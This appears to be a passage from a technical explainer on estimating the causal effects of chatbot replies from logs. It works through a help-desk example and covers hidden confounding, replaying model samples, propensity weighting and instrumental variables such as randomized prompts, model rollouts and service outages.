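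Chen and colleagues' turn-by-turn models avoid this mistake by using the turn's position instead of the conversation's final length. Their whole-conversation models, however, do adjust for length. Conversations with at least one helpful reply ran 1.4 to 3.4 turns longer after the chatbot's first response. The helpful replies may have kept people talking, in which case adjusting for length removes part of their effect. But a long conversation also has more chances to contain a helpful reply, so leaving length out would be misleading too. The turn-by-turn models are therefore more informative.

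An analyst can detect the problem by checking whether a different reply could have changed any of the adjustment variables. The log needs a timestamp for every message, note and label so that the analyst can reconstruct what was known just before the reply.

### Why the standard checks don't reveal the problem

A common check in off-policy evaluation can miss a confounder that the log does not record. In this kind of evaluation, the analyst weights each logged outcome by the probability of the reply under the new policy, divided by its propensity under the old one. If the propensities are right, the weights should average 1, so analysts often check this average. Jeunen and London prove that it also equals 1 when there is a hidden confounder and the analyst has estimated the propensities from counts in the log, whatever the new policy is.

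The help company can see this by evaluating a policy of always answering directly:

| | Propensity counted from the log | True propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for 400 urgent users who got a direct answer | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 |
| Weight for 100 exploratory users who got a direct answer | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 |
| Weight for 500 users who got a question | 0 | 0 |
| Average weight | 1 | 1 |
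| Estimated success rate | 56% | 65% |

Both sets of weights pass the check, but only the weights based on the true propensities give the right answer. Dividing the estimate by the average weight, a common refinement, changes nothing here because the average is already 1.

In Jeunen and London's simulation, the standard estimator picked the worse of two items to recommend because the old system had shown that item mostly to users who would like it. The item appeals to everyone in a niche group and nobody outside it, while the other item appeals to 70% of all users. Suppose that half of the users belong to the niche, and that the old system showed the niche item to 90% of them and to 10% of the others. In the log, 90% of the people who saw the niche item liked it, so it looks better than the other item. If the system showed it to everyone, only 50% would like it, compared with 70% for the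 other item.

These checks are still worth running, because they can catch other faults, such as propensities that the software recorded wrongly. Agreement between statistical methods doesn't rule out hidden confounding either. Kireyev used four estimators and points out that all of them assume no hidden confounder, so their agreement can't support that assumption. The help company would discover its missing memory note by comparing the log with what its software sends to the model.

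## Using the randomness in the model's own sampling

The help company's log doesn't include the memory notes, so an analyst can't compare users with the same note. For future messages, the company could measure the true effect (+10 percentage points) without storing any notes. It would run the bot twice on the same input for each message, send the first reply and save the second.

A chatbot draws its replies at random, so every message is a small experiment on one user. Athey and colleagues call these micro experiments. An ordinary log records only the reply the user got. The saved reply is useful because it is one the user could have got instead.

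### Comparing users whose two replies differ

The bot reads the memory note both times, so each draw has an 80% chance of being a direct answer for urgent users and a 20% chance for exploratory users. Among 1,000 users, the company can expect these combinations:

| | Urgent users | Exploratory users | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent a direct answer, saved a question | 80 | 80 | 65% |
| Sent a question, saved a direct answer | 80 | 80 | 55% |
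| Sent and saved a direct answer | 320 | 20 | 52% |
| Sent and saved a question | 20 | 320 | 68% |

The top row, for instance, has 500 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 80 urgent users. The analyst knows only the total and the success rate for each row, not how many users of each type it contains. Even so, the difference between the top two rows, 65% − 55% = +10 points, is the true effect.

The two rows are comparable because chance alone decided the order of the replies. For an urgent user, a direct answer followed by a question has probability 0.8 × 0.2, and the reverse order has probability 0.2 × 0.8. The two orders are equally likely for every other user too, whatever the propensity. Each type of user is therefore equally common in the two rows, and so is any other hidden characteristic. The analyst can compare the rows without knowing the propensities or what anyone wanted.

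The company can delete the note as soon as the bot has written both replies, because the note has already influenced both in the same way. Generating the second reply later from the logged text alone would not work. Suppose the bot answers directly half the time when it has no note. Then 250 users got a direct answer and have a question as their second reply, and 200 of them are urgent. Another 250 got a question and have a direct answer as their second reply, and 50 of them are urgent. The success rates in these two groups are 56% and 64%, so the estimate is again −8 points.

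Some unsent replies a company already has are also unsuitable. Many systems generate several candidates and send the one that a scoring model ranks highest. If the score depends on the memory note, urgent users will tend to get the most direct candidate, so the choice of which reply to send is no longer random. Replies from the regenerate button exist only for users who wanted another reply, and those users saw both the original and the new one.

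Running the bot twice doubles the computation needed to generate replies, although the company could run it twice for only a random sample of messages. The comparison also uses only the 320 users in the top two rows. With 1,000 users, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +21 points, and with 10,000 from about +7 to +13.

### What the comparison estimates

Let V be 1 if the user got a direct answer and 0 if the user got a question, and let V′ be the same for the unsent reply. Y is the user's outcome, and Y′ is the outcome the same user would have had after the unsent reply. The estimand that Athey and colleagues define is

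τ = E[Y − Y′ | V = 1, V′ = 0].

This is the average benefit of the direct answer among users who got one and could have got a question instead. They call it a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect because it averages over the bot's replies as well as over users.

Their main assumption is that, for any pair of replies, the user was equally likely to get either one, regardless of the user's characteristics and of how the user would have fared after each. Under that assumption, they prove that

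τ = E[Y | V = 1, V′ = 0] − E[Y | V = 0, V′ = 1].

Nobody observes Y′ for the users in the first group. But the users in the second group have the same kinds of pairs in the opposite order, and chance decided the order, so their average outcome equals the average Y′ in the first group. For a feature with many levels, such as friendliness, an analyst can compare users who got the friendlier of their two replies with users who got the less friendly one. In either case, the effect includes the influence of anything else that tends to differ between the replies, such as their length.

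The estimate also predicts what would happen if the company drew two replies and sent the direct answer whenever they differed. At present, 160 of every 1,000 users have a direct answer saved but get a question. Giving them the direct answer would produce 16 more successes and raise the overall success rate from 60% to 61.6%.

The average gives more weight to users for whom the bot is about equally likely to choose either kind of reply, because their two replies differ most often. Suppose instead that direct answers helped urgent users by 20 points and exploratory users not at all, and that the bot answered 90% of urgent and 50% of exploratory users directly. The replies would differ for 90 of the 500 urgent users and 250 of the 500 exploratory users. The estimate would be 90 × 20 / 340 = 5.3 points, although the average effect over all users is 10. An analyst who also knows each user's propensity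 q can correct this by weighting each differing pair by 1 / (q(1 − q)), whichever reply the user got.

Athey and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated lending platform. A recommender picks the two loan pitches that best suit a person's tastes and shows the person one of them at random. The aim is to find out whether concrete pitches get more loans funded. People who like concrete pitches see more of them and also fund more loans, so a simple comparison exaggerates the effect. Adjusting for recorded tastes removes this bias unless the recommender also responds to an unrecorded trait that affects funding. Comparing only people for whom the recommender picked one pitch of each kind gives the right answer in both cases.

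In their model, it doesn't work to take only the funded loans and check whether the pitch people saw was more concrete than the one they didn't see, even though chance decides which pitch they see. Funding happens after the pitch, so keeping only funded loans is another case of selecting users by something the treatment may have changed.

### When both replies are of the same kind

Athey and colleagues drop ties, which are pairs in which both replies are of the same kind. In the help company's data, 52% of users with two direct answers succeed, compared with 68% of those with two questions. This 16-point gap mostly reflects urgency, since the first group is almost entirely urgent and the second almost entirely exploratory. Counting ties as zeros in the average would also be wrong, because they make up 68% of the pairs and would shrink the estimate from 10 points to 3.2.

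The ties can still help detect hidden confounding. Among users who got a direct answer, 65% succeed if the unsent reply was a question, but only 52% if it was another direct answer. Nobody saw the unsent reply, so it can't have caused this difference. Something in the bot's input must be related both to its choice of reply and to the user's success. The company could discover this without having stored the note that explains it.

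Athey and colleagues propose a regression version of this check. They predict the outcome from a feature of the item the person saw and the same feature of the item they didn't see. If the unseen item's feature still predicts the outcome after the analyst adjusts for recorded characteristics, an unrecorded trait of the person may be responsible. With chatbot replies, the cause may also be another feature of the reply the person saw, such as its length, if it is related to the unseen reply's feature.

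### Weighting users by replay frequency

If the company has stored the complete inputs, the analyst can replay each one many times after the fact and count how often the bot answers directly. The replay frequency is an estimate of the propensity. Weighting each user by 1 divided by the propensity of the kind of reply that the user got makes it possible to use all 1,000 users:

| | Users | Successes | Replays of the same kind | Weight | Weighted successes |
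|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, direct answer | 400 | 200 | 80% | 1.25 | 250 |
| Exploratory, direct answer | 100 | 80 | 20% | 5 | 400 |
| Urgent, question | 100 | 40 | 20% | 5 | 200 |
| Exploratory, question | 400 | 280 | 80% | 1.25 | 350 |

The weighted successes are 650 for direct answers and 550 for questions. The weights for each kind of reply add up to 1,000, so the estimated success rates are 65% and 55%, and the estimated effect is again +10 points. Because this estimate uses all 1,000 users, its 95% interval is narrower than before, from about +3 to +17 points.

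Token probabilities can't simply replace the replays. Multiplying them gives the probability of one exact text, but the analyst needs the total probability of all direct answers. Many services also don't return token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) got them from only 23% of the working model endpoints they tried on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models.

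### Matching the weights to the log

It might seem more thorough to combine the two methods, by keeping only the users whose two independent replies differ and then weighting them by replay frequency. In the example, this gives an estimate of about +44 points:

(80 × 0.5 × 1.25 + 80 × 0.8 × 5 − 80 × 0.4 × 5 − 80 × 0.7 × 1.25) / 320 = 0.44.

The users whose replies differ were already balanced, with 80 of each type getting a direct answer and 80 of each type getting a question. Weighting them by replay frequency makes exploratory users count four times as much as urgent users among those who got a direct answer, and a quarter as much among those who got a question. Dividing by the total weight in each group would still give an estimate of +28.

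The right weight depends on how the unsent reply got into the log. Suppose the log contains a direct answer a and a question b for one user. Let p(a) be the probability that the bot sends a, and s(b | a) the probability that the company saves b after the bot has sent a. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the user got a rather than b:

p(a) s(b | a) / [p(a) s(b | a) + p(b) s(a | b)].

If the company draws one extra reply independently, s(b | a) is p(b) and s(a | b) is p(a). Both terms in the denominator are then p(a)p(b), so the formula gives 1/2, however unlikely either text was. But if the company keeps drawing until it gets a reply of the other kind, s(b | a) is p(b) divided by the total probability of a question, and the formula reduces to the propensity of a direct answer.

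| How the company gets the unsent reply | Chance that the user got the direct answer, given the pair | Comparison to make |
|---|---|---|
| One extra independent draw | 1/2 | Users whose replies differ, with equal weights |
| Extra draws until the other kind of reply appears | Propensity of a direct answer | All users with overlap, weighted by 1 / propensity of the reply they got |
| Two prepared replies, with software picking one at random | The software's odds | Users whose prepared replies differ, weighted by 1 / odds of the reply they got |

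A company that saves several independent draws can use all of them. The analyst counts the reply the user got as one of the draws, drops users whose draws are all the same kind, and weights the rest by 1 divided by the share of draws that match the reply they got. If four out of five draws are direct answers, a user who got a direct answer has a weight of 1.25 and one who got a question has a weight of 5. With two draws, the share is always one half for the remaining users, so their weights are equal, as in the table.

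Athey and colleagues' theorem applies replay weights to pairs that differ, so it fits the last two rows of the table but not the first. The theorem also takes the pair as given while assuming that the draws are independent. Both can't be true of a pair with one direct answer and one question, because knowing which one the user got reveals which one the company saved. They also suggest calling a model twice and dividing each text's probability by the sum of the two. If the calls are independent, this would cause the same kind of error as the +44, because each text had a one-half chance of being the one the user got, regardless of the text probabilities.

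They also use P inconsistently. They define it as the probability of the item that the person got, but one of their equations divides by 1 − P for people who got the item without the feature. That is correct only if P is the probability of the item with the feature. Their later formula for replays follows their definition, using the probability of whichever item the person got on both sides.

### How many replays to run

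Small errors in a low propensity cause large errors in the weight. If a clarifying question has a propensity of 0.2, the correct weight for a user who got one is 5. With five replays, there is a 33% chance that none is a question, in which case the analyst would have to divide by zero. Even with more replays, the weights are too high on average. Athey and colleagues approximate the relative error as (1 − P) / (MP) for M replays and a propensity P, which is 20% in this example with 20 replays.

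Including the reply the user received in the count, as well as the replays, removes most of this error. The average weight is then (1 − (1 − P)^(M + 1)) / P, which is 0.9% too low with 20 replays.

Athey and colleagues also describe a way to remove the error completely. The analyst chooses a number r and replays the input until the kind of reply the user got has come up r times. If this takes T replays, the weight is T / r, which on average is exactly 1 / P. With r = 5, a reply with a propensity of 0.8 takes about 6 replays on average, and one with a propensity of 0.2 takes 25. The average across the help company's users is 10. In the example, the randomness of the replays widens the confidence interval by 6–7% with r = 5 and by about 3% with r = 10.

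Users with extreme propensities remain a problem because they need many replays and can get very large weights. If the bot asks a certain user a question only 1% of the time, a case where it does ask has a weight of 100. Athey and colleagues therefore keep only users whose propensity lies within a range such as 5% to 95%, and the result then applies only to those users. The analyst has to apply the same range to users who got either reply, because dropping only the rare cases that need too many replays would leave similar users who got the common reply with nobody to compare them with.

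### Testing whether the replays match the deployed bot

Replay weights are valid only if the replays come from the same random process as the original replies, with the same model version, input and sampling settings. Athey and colleagues suggest a calibration test. Among inputs that get a direct answer in 80% of replays, for example, about 80% of the original replies should be direct answers. A regression of whether the original reply was a direct answer on the share of replays that were direct answers should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

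This is exact only if the analyst includes the original reply in the frequency. With five replays per input and the original left out, the expected slope in the running example is 0.74 even when nothing is wrong, because some inputs have unusually high or low frequencies by chance. The test is simpler for pairs of independent draws, since half of the users whose two draws differ should have got the direct answer.

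The calibration test doesn't detect every missing input. In the earlier case where the company generated the second replies without the note, 250 users with differing pairs got the direct answer and 250 got the question. The test would have found no problem, although the estimate was −8 instead of +10. If the bot without the note had answered directly 70% of the time, 150 users would have got the direct answer and 350 the question, and the test would have detected the problem.

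Comparing the users' recorded characteristics is a useful second check. If the method is working, users who got the direct answer from a differing pair should be similar to those who got the question. When the second reply is missing the note, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are urgent, so anything in the log related to urgency, perhaps the time of day or the type of account, would differ between the groups.

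### Models that rarely vary their replies

These methods need the bot to give both kinds of reply to the same input, but many models rarely ask clarifying questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. The models typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. If a bot had a 5% chance of asking a clarifying question on every input, two draws would differ for 9.5% of users, and the company would need about 3,400 conversations to get 320 differing pairs. If the chance were 1%, it would need about 16,000.

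Newer models vary widely in how often they ask for clarification. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which gave AI agents workplace tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Even a rate of 52% doesn't guarantee overlap, because the sessions covered seven different tasks, and a model could always ask on some tasks and never on others.

Repeated draws from the same prompt are more informative. *Generation Space Size* (2025) sampled ten replies to each of 871 prompts. At least one of the ten contained a clarifying question for 124 prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and for 382 with the similarly sized Qwen3-8B. For the 747 prompts where no Llama reply contained a question, that model therefore offers almost no comparison between asking and not asking. The help company could run the same kind of check on a few hundred stored inputs before deciding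 whether to save extra draws.

Training is partly responsible for the lack of variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 replies per prompt from versions of the open model Olmo 3. The replies amounted to about 3.4 effectively different answers before the training that turns the model into an assistant, and about 1.8 afterwards. They still varied in wording but differed less in meaning. Making the reasoning version answer without its reasoning step didn't restore the variety. Larger models may have even less variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that the larger assistant versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 mostly wrote less varied stories than the smaller ones.

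A company can add randomness on purpose, and if it sets the probabilities itself, users' hidden intent can't influence them. How it randomizes affects how much data it needs. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated a recommender with 10,000 items and estimated how well a policy that showed only the ten best would do. A thousand observations from a system that chose at random among ten promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from one that chose among all 10,000. For the help company, this suggests randomizing the choice between a direct answer and a question, rather than raising the temperature, which makes everything about the replies more random.

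### Changes to the model or its input

Replaying old conversations requires the model that produced them. Athey and colleagues note that as of 2026, providers still offered most of their older models but had withdrawn some. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep it indefinitely.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, and tracked the probabilities of the reply's first token. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Two of the providers they contacted said they couldn't share details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes, including further training, a new system prompt, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely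 to save money. Any of these could change how often the bot answers directly. Sampling a second reply at the same time as the original avoids the problem if both requests go to the same version.

Rebuilding the input is often harder than finding the model. The bot may have searched the web or checked the user's export, and the results could be different a week later. Drawing the second reply immediately solves this too, but the company has to decide at which step the two draws separate. If the bot has already looked up the export, the simplest choice is to generate both replies from the same results. Running the whole process twice could restart the user's export twice, and the second run might affect the outcome even though the user never sees its reply.

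Replay is practical when researchers have stored everything. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) examined people who played a game with help from an AI assistant. To measure how wording changed the assistant's response, the researchers reworded some of the players' messages and ran the assistant again with the same system prompt, conversation and board position. They repeated this with four models.

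The company should also decide whether to keep the full text of the unsent replies. A label such as "direct" or "question" takes up less space and may contain less private information. But if the company later wants to study another trait, such as friendliness, it will need the text to label the saved replies again.

### One reply at a time

An extra draw measures the effect of one reply with the history held fixed, the message effect that Fresh and Shin define. An analyst can repeat the comparison at the third or fourth reply, but the result applies only to users whose conversations got that far. A user who receives several of the replies being compared has only one final outcome, so the analyst can't treat those replies as if they went to different people when calculating the margin of error.

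Adding up the effects of single replies doesn't give the effect of a new policy on the whole conversation. Changing the first reply changes what users write next, and the logs contain no responses to replies that weren't sent. A second language model could play the user and continue the conversation, but the researchers who studied the game players found that simulated interactions differed from human ones, and they replayed single messages instead.

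## Using experiments and service changes as instruments

Extra draws require a saved second reply, and replay requires a record of everything the bot read. If the help company saved neither, it may still know of something outside the conversation that changed the bot's replies, such as an old A/B test (an experiment that gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users), a new model or an overloaded server. Any of these could serve as an instrument if it was unrelated to what users wanted and affected users only through the reply.

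*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) illustrates the idea with airline tickets, an example from a 2017 paper by Hartford and colleagues. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so an airline's records seem to show that higher prices sell more tickets. Fuel costs also push prices up, but they don't make anyone want to travel. An analyst can therefore use the price changes due to fuel costs to learn how customers respond to prices.

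### A random change of prompt

Suppose the company once gave a randomly chosen half of its accounts a system prompt that encourages direct answers, and the log records which accounts had it. The memory notes are still missing, and the success rates after each kind of reply are the same as before.

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent users who get a direct answer | 65% | 95% | +30 |
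| Exploratory users who get a direct answer | 5% | 35% | +30 |
| All users who get a direct answer | 35% | 65% | +30 |
| Urgent users who succeed | 46.5% | 49.5% | +3 |
| Exploratory users who succeed | 70.5% | 73.5% | +3 |
| All users who succeed | 58.5% | 61.5% | +3 |

The analyst can see only the two rows for all users. For every 100 users, the new prompt produces 30 more direct answers and 3 more successes. If the direct answers caused all the extra successes, each one raised the chance of success by 3/30, or 10 percentage points, which is the true effect.

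Comparing users by the reply they got would still give the wrong answer. Under either prompt, direct answers look 9.8 points worse than questions. The ratio avoids this problem because it compares the two halves of the accounts, which random assignment made similar.

If the company only wants to know whether to adopt the new prompt, the 3-point rise is enough. Estimating the effect of the reply requires further assumptions.

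### The conditions and the ratio

Let Z be 1 for accounts with the new prompt and 0 for accounts with the old one. As before, V is 1 if the user got a direct answer and 0 if the user got a question. An instrument has to meet four conditions:

- Relevance: the prompt changes how often the bot answers directly.
- Independence: the prompt an account has is unrelated to hidden intent and to anything else that affects success.
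- Exclusion: the prompt affects success only by changing the kind of reply.
- Monotonicity: the new prompt never turns a direct answer into a question.

Independence means that the difference in success between the two halves is the average effect of switching prompts. Exclusion means that the switch matters only to users whose reply it changes, and monotonicity means that all of these users get a direct answer instead of a question. They are the compliers. Therefore

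E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = P(complier) × E[Y(direct) − Y(question) | complier].

The same users account for the whole increase in direct answers, so

E[V | Z = 1] − E[V | Z = 0] = P(complier).

Dividing the first difference by the second gives the complier effect, here 3 / 30.

Two-stage least squares does the same calculation with regressions, which lets the analyst adjust for recorded characteristics such as the type of account. The first stage predicts V from Z and those characteristics. Without the characteristics, the predictions are 0.35 for the old prompt and 0.65 for the new one. The second stage regresses success on the prediction and the same characteristics. Success rises by 0.03 as the prediction rises by 0.30, so the slope is again 0.10. According to a tutorial from freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, running the two regressions by hand gives standard errors that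 are too small, because the second regression does not account for error in the prediction. Dedicated software corrects this. With 1,000 users, the margin of error in the example is about 20 percentage points either way.

### Whose effect the ratio measures

Because the bot's replies are partly random, any user could be a complier, meaning someone who gets a different reply because of the new prompt. The estimate weights each user by their chance of being one. The prompt raises the probability of a direct answer by 30 percentage points for both types of user, so the estimate equals the average effect over all users.

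This is rarely true in practice. Suppose half the users were urgent and half exploratory, and direct answers helped urgent users by 20 points and exploratory users not at all. Suppose also that the prompt raised the share of direct answers by 50 points among urgent users and by 10 among exploratory ones. The ratio would be (50 × 20 + 10 × 0) / 60 = 16.7 points, while the average effect over all users would be 10. A prompt that mainly changed the replies to exploratory users would give a much lower estimate from the same population.

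A large experiment at Alibaba shows how much this can matter. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 new customer-service agents, about half of whom were randomly given access to an AI assistant. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. Access raised customers' ratings by 0.042 on a five-point scale. But agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, so the estimated effect of using them in every chat was about four times as large, at 0.184. Use raised ratings by an estimated 2.1 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, but lowered them by an estimated 1.5 among the top fifth, for whom the 0.184 average therefore has the wrong sign. The lowest-rated agents also used the assistant about twice as often as the highest-rated ones, so they had more influence on the average.

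The estimates apply to an even narrower population when few people accept an offer. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a healthcare experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot, which 17.1% of them used. Using it raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 16.1 percentage points and lowered the chance of another visit within two weeks by 7 points. These effects are about five times those of access alone. These estimates apply to patients who use a chatbot when given access, and the other 83% might have reacted differently.

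If the new prompt makes direct answers less likely for some users, the ratio may not be an average of the effects of direct answers on any group of users. Suppose the prompt tells the bot to match the user's pace, and direct answers become 60 points more common among urgent users and 20 points less common among exploratory ones. If a direct answer raises the success rate by 5 points for urgent users and 20 points for exploratory users, success rises by 3 points in the first group and falls by 4 in the second. If the groups are the same size, success falls by half a point overall while direct answers become 20 points more common, so the ratio is −2.5 points even though direct answers help everyone. Fresh and Shin warn that an uncivil bot could cause the same problem by making some conversations more civil.

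### Prompts that change several things at once

Suppose the new prompt also makes the bot include a link to the export guide, which raises success by 2 points whichever kind of reply the user gets. Success rises by 5 points instead of 3, so the ratio is 5 / 30, or about 17 points. The error is much larger with a weaker prompt that makes direct answers only 5 points more common. The direct answers add half a point to success and the link adds 2, so the ratio is 2.5 / 5, or 50 points. The error equals the prompt's direct effect on success divided by its effect on the share of direct answers.

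Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* that prompts asking for a single style have many such side effects. They told each of three small language models to adopt one style, such as being concise, and compared its reply with one written without that instruction. Another model judged which reply showed more of each of 12 styles, such as expertise and helpfulness. If the instruction had no side effects, the reply written with it would have been chosen in about 50% of comparisons on the other styles. But replies written to be concise seemed more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons and more helpful in 23.2%, and replies written to be engaging were longer in 74.6%.

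If any of these other traits affects the outcome, the exclusion restriction fails. Athey and colleagues' friendliness prompt could have this problem, because in Cho and colleagues' data, replies that seemed friendlier were generally also longer.

Rewriting the prompt may not solve the problem. When Cho and colleagues told Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, its reply seemed more expert in 71% of comparisons, up from 28%, but more concise in only 48%, down from 81%. That 48% is about chance, so the combined prompt would be useless as an instrument for conciseness. These results come from single replies and an AI judge, and the side effects varied between models, so a company would have to measure those of its own prompt.

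Fresh and Shin note that an analyst needs enough instruments to separate the features that an assignment changes. Suppose that long replies raise success by 5 points, direct answers raise it by 10, and the company has tested two prompts against the old one:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of direct answers | +30 | +10 |
| Change in share of long replies | −20 | +20 |
| Change in success rate | +2 | +2 |
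| Ratio using direct answers only | 6.7 | 20 |

Neither ratio is right. If a is the effect of a direct answer and b is the effect of a long reply, the tests give two equations, 0.3a − 0.2b = 2 and 0.1a + 0.2b = 2. Adding them gives 0.4a = 4, so a = 10 and b = 5. This works if the two effects are additive and the same for everyone, and if no third trait matters. The two prompts also have to change the traits in different proportions, because two versions of the same wording would give nearly the same equation.

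Mislabelled replies also distort the ratio, even if the prompt has no side effects. If a classifier mislabels 10% of each kind of reply, the measured rise in direct answers shrinks from 30 points to 24, and the estimate grows to 3 / 0.24 = 12.5. A similar difficulty affects *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which used random assignment as an instrument for whether people thought a campaign message came from an AI or a human. At the end of a long survey, over 95% of those in the AI condition identified the source correctly, but only 61–65% of those in the human condition did. The source may still have influenced people when they read the message, even if they later forgot it, which would violate exclusion.

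### What weak-instrument tests can detect

An instrument is weak if its effect on the reply is small compared with the noise in the data. The ratio's denominator is then close to zero, so small chance differences change the estimate a lot. Two-stage least squares estimates are also biased towards the confounded raw comparison.

The usual test of an instrument's strength is the first-stage F-statistic. For a single switch, F is the square of a ratio, the change in the share of direct answers divided by the standard error of that change. With 1,000 users, the 30-point change gives an F of about 99 and a 5-point change gives about 2.5. A common rule is that F should be at least 10, which, according to a freeCodeCamp tutorial, limits the bias to about a tenth of the bias in the raw comparison. The tutorial adds that later research found this threshold too lenient in some settings.

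The F-statistic doesn't use the outcome, so it can't detect a violation of exclusion. With 100,000 users, the 5-point change would have an F of about 250, but the link to the export guide in the prompt would still make the estimate 50 instead of 10.

A safer way to get an interval from a weak instrument is to test possible effects one at a time. To test an effect of 10 points, the analyst subtracts 10 points from the outcome of everyone who got a direct answer and compares the two prompts again. The average is now 58.5 − 0.35 × 10 = 55 with the old prompt and 61.5 − 0.65 × 10 = 55 with the new one, so an effect of 10 points is compatible with the data. The interval contains every effect for which the remaining difference could be due to chance. This method, the Anderson–Rubin test, still assumes exclusion. It remains valid when the instrument is weak, though the interval may then be too wide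 to be useful.

### Randomised prompts and past A/B tests

If the company randomises the prompt, it knows that independence holds and can measure relevance. Exclusion is the most doubtful condition, for the reasons Cho and colleagues' results illustrate. A short instruction about when to ask questions is a better candidate instrument than a rewrite of the whole prompt.

Many companies have already run dozens of A/B tests for other purposes. Hartford and colleagues used such tests as instruments in search advertising. Old tests provide the several different changes to the replies that the two-equation method needs. But a test of a new page layout is a poor instrument for the kind of reply if the layout also makes the export button easier to find. The analyst also has to keep every account in its randomly assigned group, including accounts that stopped using the bot.

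Random offers of a chatbot raise the same question about exclusion. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) used an offer of GPT-4 in a large online coding class as an instrument for GPT-4 use, and concluded that adopters did better in the exam. The paper acknowledges that exclusion can't be verified, but argues that the offer itself should have had little effect on exam performance. It also found, however, that the offer reduced engagement with the class. If engagement fell among students who never used GPT-4, the offer could have affected their exam results without any use of GPT-4.

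### Staged rollouts and model updates

A company often releases a new prompt or model to a few accounts at a time. If it chooses the order at random, accounts that already have the new version are comparable with accounts still waiting for it. Independence is doubtful if the company starts with business customers or volunteers instead.

The comparison also has to stay within the same period. If every account switches on the same day, anything else that changes around then will affect the estimate. If success would have risen by 2 points anyway because a busy season ended, comparing the weeks before and after the switch would give 5 / 30, the same 17-point estimate as the link to the export guide. If some accounts haven't switched, the company can subtract the change among them, as long as both groups would have changed by the same amount without the switch.

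For model updates, exclusion is the hardest condition to believe. A new model may ask fewer questions, but it probably also gives more accurate answers and writes at a different speed. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) show that even the way text appears on the screen can matter. They studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. For some repeated questions, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, which appeared gradually, and showing a stored one, which appeared almost at once. Excluding ties, showing a stored answer lowered its chance of winning a vote by 25.8 percentage points. The effect also appeared with identical texts, which won 57% of such votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once.

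Their data also show why timing matters for rollouts. The share of stored answers rose from 42% to 74% in early April 2026, so they compared answers from the same week. They also compared answers to the same question, because some questions were more likely than others to get a stored answer.

An update is a better instrument for the effect of the whole model than for the effect of one kind of reply, because the extra accuracy and speed are part of the whole model's effect.

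### Outages and bans

An outage prevents people from using a chatbot, so it can help estimate the effect of using one. It can't separate the effect of direct answers from that of clarifying questions, because users get neither.

Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, used ChatGPT outages to study 113 students in two programming courses at a Dutch university. They couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each student's code matched ChatGPT's solutions. Their instrument was the length of any outages while the student was working on a question. In an ordinary regression, submitting code identical to ChatGPT's was associated with a grade 0.18 higher on that question, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.02 lower on later ones. With the instrument, the estimated loss on later questions grew to 0.06, and the estimate for the current question became too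 imprecise to interpret. The two first stages had F-statistics of 13.91 and 5.60, so the instrument may also be weak.

Independence is the most doubtful condition here, because students who spend longer on a question are exposed to more outages. Lehmann and colleagues adjust for the time taken. But using ChatGPT probably changes how long a question takes, so they may be adjusting for an effect of the treatment. Measuring outages over a fixed period after each student started would avoid this problem, though students could still choose when to start.

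Several studies have used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared how programmers' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub changed in Italy and elsewhere. Among users affiliated with an organisation, the ban had no systematic effect on overall activity but made software releases less likely. This design assumes that Italian and other programmers would have followed the same trend without the ban.

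Many Italians seem to have found ways around the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) estimates that on 3 April the ban raised the share of Google searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, by 52.2 percentage points. *Beyond Code* (2025) points out that such workarounds make the effect of losing ChatGPT look smaller than it was. If 40% of users kept their access, the average effect of the ban would be 60% of the effect on those who lost it. Dividing the average effect by 0.6 would correct this, provided the ban didn't affect the people who got around it.

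### Slow replies at busy times

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also used overloaded servers as an instrument for waiting time. For each of 324,029 compar:IA conversations, they calculated how slow the same models had been for other visitors that day, adjusting for answer length. This strongly predicted the visitor's own wait (F = 1,066). Doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points in an ordinary regression and about 1.4 with the instrument, though the second estimate was much less certain.

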